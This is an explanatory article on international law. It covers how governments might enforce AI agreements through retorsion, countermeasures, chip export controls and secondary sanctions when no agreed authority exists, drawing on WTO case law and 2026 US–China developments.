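# Enforcing international AI agreements by unilateral sanctions when no authority is agreed

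## What is an AI agreement without an agreed enforcer?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a set of promises between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, will build or use AI systems. A few such agreements exist, and researchers have proposed much stricter ones, such as agreements to limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a single model. Unilateral enforcement means that one government, or a small group of governments, concludes that another has broken its promise and imposes a penalty on its own initiative. It might stop selling chips to the other country, freeze bank accounts or shut the country's firms out of its market. Governments have acted this way for decades in disputes over weapons, trade and the environment. The practice is still mostly hypothetical for AI agreements because, as of December 2026, no binding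 agreement limits the development of the most capable models. Most of the evidence on whether unilateral enforcement is lawful, or works, therefore comes from those older fields.

Inside a country, a court decides whether somebody broke a rule, and police or bailiffs enforce the decision. The loser may think the judge got it wrong but will seldom deny that the judge was entitled to rule. Between states, no one regularly does either job. There is no world police force, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, can rule on a dispute only if the states involved have consented. The UN Security Council can order all member states to impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

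When states draft an agreement, they can name a court, council or other body and accept in advance that its ruling on a breach will bind them all. Such a body is an *agreed authority*. It doesn't need to enforce its own rulings. The World Trade Organization, for example, lets the state that wins a dispute raise its own tariffs against the loser. Without an agreed authority, a government that believes it has been wronged must both judge the case and carry out the penalty. The accused government can reach the opposite judgment, which has the same legal weight.

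What a wronged government may lawfully do in response depends first on whether the other government broke a treaty or a political commitment. A *treaty* is a written agreement that international law makes binding on the states that have consented to it. States usually consent by ratification, the formal step that follows signature and often needs a parliament's approval. A *political commitment* is a declaration or understanding between states that is not legally binding. Governments keep many political commitments and break some treaties, so a promise's legal status doesn't show how sincere it is.

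A *sanction* is a penalty for conduct that a state or an international body objects to. It is *unilateral* when one state or a group of states, even thirty acting together, imposes it under its own law without a mandate from the Security Council or a treaty body. A unilateral sanction may be legal or illegal. If it breaks no obligation owed to the target, lawyers call it *retorsion*. Examples include refusing visas and calling off a summit. If it does break an obligation, the state imposing it needs a legal excuse. One possible excuse is that the sanction is a *countermeasure*, a non-forcible act that would normally be illegal but that international law excuses because it responds to another state's earlier breach of a legal obligation. Breaking a political commitment is not such a breach, so a state can respond to it with retorsion but not with a countermeasure.

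### What the existing instruments provide

Only one of the main international instruments on AI is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties undertake to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

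Article 29 deals with disputes in a single sentence, which requires parties that disagree about what the Convention means to seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". One of those means is the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of every member of the treaty. According to the official commentary, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the Conference helps to settle disputes in a "non-binding, consultative capacity", and only if the parties to the dispute agree to use it. They must also agree between themselves on any further procedure. The Conference may also recommend a reading of an unclear legal term, which the commentary describes as a joint opinion that parties should take into account in good faith. A government that ignored the recommendation would be expected to explain why, but the recommendation is not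 a ruling. A party with a grievance cannot insist on a meeting, because the Council of Europe's Secretary General has to convene the Conference only when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, asks for one.

The nearest thing to a penalty is Article 23(8), under which the Conference may restrict the participation of a party that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's founding statute. A similar rule covers non-members with which the Committee of Ministers has cut off relations. Breaching the AI treaty does not in itself trigger either restriction, and a restricted party loses only its full part in the meetings. Each party handles day-to-day supervision itself, reporting on its own performance and designating its own oversight body.

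Even a court with full powers could do little about the largest AI models under this treaty. Article 3 does not require parties to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That last exemption would mostly cover a very large training run before the model's release. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemptions, which also cover most private-sector activity, to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

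Each party also chooses its own method for private companies and may change it at any time. The declarations so far differ. The European Union will rely on its AI Act, Norway has committed to applying the Convention's principles to private actors, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A government that wanted to accuse Ukraine of breaking this provision would first have to show what those measures should be.

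The Convention is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then takes effect at the start of the first calendar month after a three-month wait. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. In late October, the status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed the EU's as the only ratification among 21 signatories. Even if the other four ratifications had come the next day, the treaty would have taken effect in February 2027 at the earliest. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed, but China has not.

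A signature still has some legal effect, though. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, cites a rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties under which a state that has signed an agreement must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, even before ratifying it. The article also quotes the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of binding law, but so far governments have used it to show where they stand.

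The United States and China have made only political commitments to each other on AI. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI for November, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They issued separate statements, and the Chinese one was a single page with few details. In mid-November the US broadcaster VOA (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that the two sides still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials. The channel is meant to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from growing into a security crisis. The obvious way to break such a promise is to conceal an incident, but neither report mentions a definition of "incident",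 a deadline for giving notice or any consequence for failing to do so.

The understanding on military AI is vaguer still. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent described an agreed rule about launching operations, while Xinhua reported an aim that Xi proposed.

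A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Suppose an officer approves a mission and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets. Under Bessent's wording, the agreement may not have been broken, because a human was involved in the launch. Whether it was broken under Xinhua's wording is debatable. The name of the technology is also unsettled. The White House stated in September that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's account of Shenzhen uses "AI".

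Four days before that meeting, the United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom) signed the San Francisco Declaration. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a group the US government launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories want to protect, calls their protection "a shared endeavor" and provides for working groups. It has no clauses on disputes, breach, penalties or its own legal status. The signatories "recognize", "affirm" and "declare", verbs that governments usually choose when they don't mean to create legal duties.

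The Declaration mentions enforcement once, in a preamble line about "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". This means the ten governments plan to work together to enforce each one's own national law. That could make unilateral sanctions against outsiders easier to coordinate, but it gives no signatory a means of holding another to the text. Asked about the Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

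The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact has the most signatories of any AI agreement and the weakest requirements. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, signed it in February 2026. It sets out seven "pillars" of cooperation, from economic growth to trusted AI, and MeriTalk, a US news site on government technology, describes it as non-binding.

None of these instruments empowers any body to order a penalty. The Convention, the only treaty among them, provides a forum for discussion and is still awaiting ratifications; the others are political commitments. Under these texts, no state yet owes another a legal obligation, except that signatories must not defeat the Convention's purpose. A government that thought another had broken its Shenzhen promise could respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful measures, but the broken promise would not excuse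 an otherwise illegal act. The United States already restricts chip sales to China under its own export law, for its own reasons. Some proposals go to the opposite extreme. A 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, would let a single party act against prohibited development, even by force.

### A case: three states and one unclear word

The existing texts are too loose to show what happens when states make a precise, binding promise and still disagree about it, so a hypothetical treaty is a better example.

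States A, B and C ratify an agreement that caps the training of any AI model at 10^25 FLOP. FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and their total is a common measure of how much computation went into training a model. The states also promise to keep selling each other AI chips for monitored use, so that no state that accepts the cap has to fear being cut off, but they do not name a tribunal.

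Developers often use an existing model to write some of the training material for a new one, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. This also takes computing power, sometimes a lot, and the treaty leaves open whether it counts towards the cap.

B now builds a model. It uses 8×10^24 FLOP for training and another 6×10^24 to generate the training data. If only the first figure counts, B has used 80% of its allowance. If both count, the total is 1.4×10^25 and B is 40% over. Assume the monitoring works and all three governments accept these numbers. Their only dispute is then whether "training" includes generating the data.

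A can reasonably argue that the cap is meant to limit how capable a model becomes, and that the generated data is part of what makes it capable. If generating data doesn't count toward the cap, a developer can shift work from training to data generation, and the cap will limit less every year. B can reasonably reply that the treaty limits training, and that producing data means running a finished model, which is the same operation as answering a customer's question. If A had wanted that included, it could have asked for it during the negotiations. It is also unclear where the counting would stop, since the older model that wrote the data also took computing power to train. It is quite possible that both governments signed in good faith, each thinking its own reading too obvious to write down.

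State A wants to stop selling chips to state B. If A had never promised to sell them, stopping would be retorsion and would need no excuse. But A did promise, so its embargo breaks the treaty on its face, and whether A has an excuse depends on whether B broke the treaty first, which the two states dispute. If A's reading of the treaty is correct, the embargo may qualify as a countermeasure. If B's is correct, only A is in breach, and B might claim a countermeasure of its own, such as refusing to let monitors see its chips. Both governments would sincerely claim to be upholding the agreement.

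A purely political commitment would avoid this legal puzzle, because A could halt its sales without breaking any law. But B could also lawfully train a model of any size.

C also sells chips to B, and B has done nothing to C that it hasn't done equally to A. If C keeps selling, B may be able to replace much of what A withholds. If C joins the embargo, it adopts A's reading of the treaty and takes on the same legal risk. C's lawyers can form their own view of the treaty, but neither A nor B has agreed to accept that view.

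## Which penalties may a state impose without any special legal right?

If A never promised to sell B chips, its embargo is only retorsion, and the dispute over the word "training" doesn't affect whether the embargo is lawful. Franchini (2023) writes in *Extraterritorial sanctions in response to global security challenges* that states can use retorsion at any time and for whatever reason, for example by withdrawing voluntary foreign aid. The state doesn't have to prove that the target did anything wrong, warn it first or keep the penalty proportionate, and the penalty is lawful even if the state is mistaken about the facts.

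Retorsion is useful where no authority is agreed, because it leaves nothing for an authority to decide. It is also the main lawful response to a broken political commitment. If Washington concluded that Beijing had hidden an AI incident it was supposed to report, it could call off the AI dialogue or refuse visas to the officials involved without having to show anyone evidence. Beijing could do the same on a suspicion that Washington found absurd, and a government acting in bad faith is equally free to use retorsion.

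Before imposing a penalty, a state has to consider all its promises, not only those in the AI agreement. As members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, the United States and China have accepted limits on how they restrict trade. A penalty that an AI agreement does not prohibit may still violate a trade treaty from 1994.

### Chips, models, visas and laboratories

Chip export controls are probably the strongest tool and the one with the most legal obstacles. They can violate a promise to supply chips in the AI agreement, which was A's problem, as well as the WTO's rules on goods.

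Refusing access to cloud computing or to an AI model is legally safer. The WTO's services agreement, GATS, mainly protects foreign companies that sell services. A Chinese firm that wants to rent American computing power is a customer, and it is hard to find a GATS rule that gives customers a right to buy. When China complained to the WTO about US chip controls, its only GATS claim concerned how the United States administers its restrictions on what American persons may do.

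The United States has already used export law to cut off model access, though against one of its own companies and not to punish another state. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person", wherever located. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Bloomberg News saw the letter, and Business Standard carried its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

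Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, according to Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Two weeks later the department let trusted organisations on a list use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

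The episode left open what Anthropic would have been exporting. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can stay on an American server while people abroad use the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) treats this as the central unsettled question, because export law developed around things that cross borders. The government also repealed its separate control on the weights of advanced models in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A state that wanted to use model access as a sanction would have to decide whom to cut off and find a way to identify them. If its companies could only switch the model off for everyone, the penalty would also hit partners that had kept to the agreement.

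Visa bans raise fewer difficulties, since international law mostly leaves each state to decide which foreigners it admits. But treaties can limit that choice. The United States has agreed to let delegates travel to the UN's headquarters in New York, and many WTO members have promised to admit some foreign staff who provide services. If an AI treaty gave inspectors a right of entry, refusing them visas would break that treaty.

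A government can usually drop foreign scientists from research it funds, unless a contract or a science agreement guarantees them a place. The United States and China renewed their science agreement for five years in December 2024. Such agreements generally let either side withdraw after a notice period, so a government could give notice, wait for the period to end, and then exclude the scientists without breaching the agreement.

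Franchini notes that financial penalties may conflict with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty if they restrict international payments for current transactions, such as imports.

### Do chip controls break trade law?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the WTO's main treaty on goods. Article XI prohibits restrictions on exports other than duties and similar charges, and expressly mentions export licences. Article I requires each member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any country, a rule known as most-favoured-nation treatment. US chip controls appear to break both articles. Exporters need a licence to sell many advanced chips to China, and officials review those applications with a presumption of refusal, while they review applications for some other destinations with a presumption of approval.

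Even so, Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers the question surprisingly close, mainly because no WTO panel (a small group of experts who hear a dispute) has ever answered it. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged how the United States licensed exports to eastern Europe. The other members considered only the treaty's security exception, not whether the licences discriminated, and rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. South Korea made a similar complaint against Japan in 2019 but withdrew it in 2023.

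Cases without a security angle are less favourable to the United States. In 1988 a panel found against Japan over semiconductor export licences that took up to three months to issue. In 1999 a panel on Indian import licences held that any licence that officials are free to refuse is a restriction under Article XI. But a later panel on Chinese raw materials accepted that a licence could be lawful if it merely carried out a restriction that another WTO provision allowed, including the security exception, and if officials did not have unlimited discretion. That reasoning is rather circular for chips, because whether there is a breach then depends on whether there is an excuse for it.

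China started its own case, DS615, on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China alleged that the controls were meant to preserve an American technological lead and forced other countries to follow US policy. The United States agreed to hold consultations, the compulsory first stage, but replied that national security was a political matter the WTO could not review. It let Taiwan join the talks but not Russia. China has since expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025.

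The case had not reached a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in April 2026. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending and has no entry after February 2023. China could have asked for a panel long ago. It may not want the security exception read narrowly, since it also restricts exports and, in an earlier case, urged a panel to show "extreme caution" about a member's security interests.

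Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding also forbids a member to decide for itself that another member has broken a WTO agreement. The member must bring a case and get authorisation before it retaliates. In 1999 a WTO panel examined Section 301, the statute under which the US government investigates and punishes foreign trade practices. The panel found that the statute's wording reserved a right to decide that a member had broken the rules before WTO proceedings had finished. It let the statute stand only because the US government had committed not to use it that way.

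Article 23 does not stop a government from concluding that another has broken an AI treaty, because an AI treaty is not a WTO agreement. But if the penalty restricts trade, the government still needs a justification that WTO law recognises, and the breach of some other treaty is probably not enough. Mexico tried this argument in a dispute that the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2006. Its tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar had hurt American producers of corn syrup. Mexico said that the United States had broken a promise on sugar under the North American Free Trade Agreement and had then prevented a panel under that agreement from forming. The Appellate Body rejected the defence because the exception Mexico relied on allows measures to secure compliance with "laws or regulations", which means domestic law, not another state's treaty obligations. It reasoned that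 a broader reading would lead the WTO to decide disputes about other treaties.

Mexico was in much the same position as a party to an AI treaty that has no working tribunal. Writing trade penalties into the AI treaty would help only partly. Jaffe cites WTO guidance that trade bans need a justification under WTO law even when they come from another treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. The parties to an AI treaty could promise not to sue each other at the WTO over agreed penalties, but that promise would not bind a chip-exporting country outside the treaty.

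### How far does the security exception stretch?

Whether a state may impose chip controls depends almost entirely on GATT Article XXI. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. The two relevant ones are trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies.

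The first panel to rule on this, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), took a middle position. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that the panel had no power to examine its reason. The panel held that judges can determine whether an emergency exists. It defined emergencies to include armed conflict and "heightened tension or crisis", according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In an emergency, the state itself judges which measures are necessary, provided that it acts in good faith and the measures are plausibly connected to its security.

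Russia won the case because it was plainly in an armed conflict with Ukraine. The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency. That rule is awkward for anyone hoping to enforce a treaty, because a government can help create a crisis and then cite it as a defence.

Saudi Arabia failed the plausibility test a year later. It had refused to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television, citing its fears about terrorism and extremism. A panel accepted both the fears and the emergency, but could not see how not prosecuting the broadcaster would make Saudi Arabia safer.

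Panels went further in December 2022, when they ruled against tariffs on steel and aluminium that the United States had justified on national security grounds. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each complained. The panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that a worldwide glut of steel was not. Another panel ruled against a US requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", and described an emergency as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. Kim (2025), writing about US subsidies for chip factories, reads the case law as limiting the exception to war or a complete severance of relations. That seems slightly too strict, because the Hong Kong ruling includes a "near-breakdown" and the Russian one refers to "heightened tension". Panels are also not formally bound by each other's decisions.

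On any of these readings, it would be hard to call US–Chinese relations an emergency in a month when the two presidents held a summit. Breaking a cap on training compute would not obviously create an emergency either, especially if the two sides disagreed about whether anyone had broken it.

The provision on military supplies is more promising because it does not require an emergency. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* explains why chips are a hard case for it. They have both civilian and military uses, and the United States defends its controls by pointing to China's military modernisation. Czechoslovakia objected in 1949 that almost anything could count as a contribution to a country's war potential, and no panel has decided where the limit lies for chips. A government relying on this provision would do better to justify its penalty by the target's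 military activity than by its broken promise, since the exception protects security and doesn't provide for punishment.

### Appealing to an empty bench

The target of a chip embargo may win its case before a WTO panel and still get nothing. The losing government can appeal, and the ruling then has no binding effect until the appeal is heard. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States refuses to let members appoint new judges. The United States blocked the process for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

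In a case brought by China, a WTO panel found on 30 January 2026 that US tax credits for clean energy discriminated against imports and recommended that the United States withdraw them by 1 October, as Reuters reported in The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The United States appealed within weeks. According to ABC Color's *EEUU apela y deja en el limbo la disputa con China* (2026), the case will stay frozen, like dozens of others, unless the two governments reach a deal or agree on another method such as arbitration. The United States had appealed the steel rulings in the same way in January 2023.

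The WTO's courts, then, are an agreed authority only until the losing country appeals. China, the EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate without a final ruling when a country blocks a case by appealing to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges.

### Penalties that reach into third countries

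B can get round an embargo by buying its chips from C or by renting computing power in a fourth country, so sanctioning states try to control what happens abroad. They may use secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for dealing with the target, or export rules that still apply to a product or technology after it has left the country.

US chip controls rely heavily on the second method. Under the US foreign direct product rules, a chip made entirely abroad can require an American licence because its manufacturer used American technology or equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the reach of these rules in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. In May 2025, the bureau also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, which are Chinese, risks violating US rules (Mondaq,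 *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

On 16 November 2026 the bureau also regulated who may use the chips. The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule applies beyond the immediate customer, so it also covers a firm that rents the computers to train a model for a Chinese company.

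The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them.

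China's Foreign Ministry called the US rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. If those understandings were only political, China's lawful response would be retorsion. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened "countermeasures" if the United States persisted. Governments often use that word for any retaliation, but countermeasures in the legal sense would require an earlier breach by the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

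Under the law of jurisdiction, a state generally needs some link to conduct abroad before it may regulate foreigners there, such as a connection to its territory or the nationality of the people involved. Franchini finds that secondary sanctions fit poorly with the recognised links. His main example is the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, under which the United States penalises anyone, of any nationality, who deals in certain property that Cuba confiscated. Many states regard measures of this kind as unlawful.

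There is a serious argument, though, that a secondary sanction is retorsion against a company. Most secondary sanctions work by closing the sanctioning state's own banks or markets to the foreign firm, and foreigners have no general right to use either.

The same defence partly covers the November rule. An American supplier that sells new chips on condition that the buyer won't rent them to Chinese firms is withholding something it never promised, and the buyer can refuse the terms. But the rule also applies to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre abroad must get US permission before it starts providing the restricted computing power, even if it bought its chips before the rule existed. Washington would answer that controlled chips remain subject to US export law wherever they are, and that buyers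 knew this. A Malaysian official could fairly ask why a sale completed two years ago should let the United States restrict a Malaysian company's choice of customers.

Some governments have passed *blocking laws*, which forbid their own companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. The EU's dates from 1996, when the US Helms-Burton Act on Cuba took effect. It prohibits compliance with the US laws listed in an annex, bars European courts from enforcing related US judgments and lets companies sue for damages. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the US laws can ask the European Commission for an exemption. In 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, the EU added US sanctions on Iran to the annex. Many large European firms pulled out of Iran anyway because they depended on the American market. The EU wrote the annex for measures on Cuba and Iran, not for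 chip controls.

China followed with blocking rules in January 2021 and an Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law that June. The rules require companies to report foreign measures that stop them from trading normally with a third country, and the Commerce Ministry may order them not to comply with those measures. The law allows a Chinese firm to sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against it. A data centre operator with business in both China and the United States could therefore break Chinese law by following the US rule, or US law by ignoring it. An operator in Malaysia with no assets in China has much less to fear from a Chinese court than from losing its supply of Nvidia chips.

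### Is economic pressure itself unlawful?

Everything so far assumes that a state may put pressure on another as long as doing so breaks no specific promise. Many developing countries disagree, arguing that economic coercion violates the duty of non-intervention, which protects each state's right to run its own affairs. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration supports them, stating that no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights.

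The Assembly has repeated the point many times. In June 2025 it voted by 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to make 4 December the International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures. The United States and the EU's members voted against it. Many more states vote to condemn the US embargo on Cuba, as the Assembly has done every year since 1992. The vote was 187 to 2 in 2024, with one abstention, and 165 to 7 in October 2025, with 12 abstentions. Most EU governments vote with the majority on Cuba because they object to the embargo's effects on European companies.

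The US replies that every state has a sovereign right to decide with whom it trades. The EU defends its own sanctions as targeted and consistent with international law, and criticizes only extraterritorial ones. That distinction has become harder to maintain since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because the EU now requires exporters of some sensitive goods to forbid their foreign customers from reselling the goods to Russia.

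General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but they can be evidence of customary law, which develops when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Here, however, state practice is evidence against a customary ban on unilateral sanctions. China, for example, votes against unilateral coercive measures but has frozen the assets of American arms manufacturers that sell to Taiwan. It keeps its legal position consistent by describing its own sanctions as countermeasures.

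In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice defined a prohibited intervention as coercion on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system. The United States had ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and then imposed a complete trade embargo. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, but it found that the embargo violated a friendship treaty between the two countries. When measures intended as retorsion prove unlawful, it is usually because they likewise break a commitment the state has made.

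The judgment doesn't settle every case. Franchini thinks some sanctions probably violate the rule because of their intensity and aims. Defenders of sanctions answer that penalizing a choice is different from preventing it. This argument is persuasive when the sanctioned country can buy what it needs elsewhere, but less so when a few allied governments control nearly all the supply, as they do with the most advanced chips.

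Under the court's test, a state that has ratified a cap on training compute is no longer free to exceed it, so pressure to respect the cap does not interfere with a free choice. A state that has made only a political commitment keeps that freedom in law. An embargo to enforce that commitment is easier to justify under trade and treaty rules, since it may not break any promise made by the state imposing it, but it comes closer to what the 1970 declaration condemns.

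## When may a state suspend its own obligations to answer a breach?

State A promised to keep selling chips to state B, so it cannot defend its embargo as retorsion. It needs a legal ground for breaking its promise, and there are two in international law. A can leave the treaty in force and temporarily withhold the chips as a countermeasure, or it can suspend the treaty for *material breach*, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The two grounds have different conditions and leave B with different duties.

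The rules on countermeasures come mainly from the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created to codify international law. The Commission finished its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) after more than forty years of work. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "takes note" of them and commends them to governments, in a resolution that Tams (2002) quotes. But courts treat many of them as a statement of customary law.

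### The conditions for a countermeasure

Article 22 contains the excuse itself, and Articles 49 to 53 contain the tests.

The target must have broken an international obligation. A sincere but mistaken belief that it did is not enough. According to the Commission's commentary, reprinted in the collection *Countermeasures*, a state relying on its own assessment "does so at its own risk". If that assessment proves wrong, the state that imposed the penalty has itself broken the law.

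Under Article 49, a state may also take countermeasures only to induce the other state to comply, which means ending the breach, if it is still going on, and making reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising. A state may not use countermeasures to punish, however serious the breach. Countermeasures therefore have to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. A state with several effective options should pick one that lets it resume its obligations later.

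Mexico failed this test over its tax on sweetened drinks, which it had already defended unsuccessfully at the WTO. American companies also challenged the tax before investment tribunals, and Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure against US breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2007 one tribunal found that Mexico had not adopted the tax to induce the United States to comply, and that it could have pursued that aim without harming foreign investors. A second tribunal held in 2008 that the companies had rights of their own under the agreement, which a countermeasure against their government could not remove.

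A state may not suspend some obligations, whatever the other side has done. Under Article 50, a countermeasure cannot involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or the humanitarian bans on reprisals, or breach a peremptory norm (a rule from which no state may depart, such as the prohibition of genocide). A state must also respect the inviolability of diplomats, embassies and their archives, and follow any dispute procedure that applies between the two governments. These last two rules exist because governments in a dispute need a way to talk and to settle it. A state can't arrest a diplomat as a countermeasure, though it can still expel one, because expulsion is lawful anyway.

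Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. It need not concern the same subject as the breach, so a government could answer a violation of a fishing treaty by withholding landing rights from the other country's airline. But the Commission considers a countermeasure more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one.

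Under Article 52, the injured state must call on the other state to stop the breach and make reparation, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. It can do all this at nearly the same time. If urgent measures are needed to preserve its rights, it may take them before giving notice. For example, it may freeze the other government's foreign bank accounts without warning, because a government that knew of the plan could empty them in an afternoon.

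A state may not start countermeasures, and must suspend existing ones, if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. The tribunal must already exist, so a treaty clause that provides for appointing arbitrators later doesn't count. A debate in the Security Council doesn't count either. If the accused state obstructs the proceedings or ignores the ruling, countermeasures are allowed again.

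Under Article 53, countermeasures must end as soon as the other state has complied with its obligations, which may include making reparation as well as stopping the breach.

### A plane at Orly and a dam on the Danube

The Commission took much of Article 52 from a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France, reported in the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). Pan American World Airways planned six weekly flights from the US West Coast to Paris, with passengers changing in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. The French authorities refused permission, arguing that the two countries' air agreement covered such changes only in France or the United States.

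Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May, French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport and ordered the captain to return to London without letting anyone off. The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 9 May its aviation regulator ordered two French airlines to file their flight schedules, and on 31 May it ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris from 12 July. The second order never took effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July.

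The arbitrators decided two to one that Pan Am had the right to change planes in London. They also found unanimously that the US response was lawful, although the parties had agreed that this answer would be only advisory. On proportionality, the tribunal admitted that it could make only a "very approximative appreciation". It considered both the airlines' losses and the principle at stake, which mattered beyond one route because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. Paul Reuter, the arbitrator appointed by France, accepted this reasoning but seriously doubted that the US measures were in fact proportionate.

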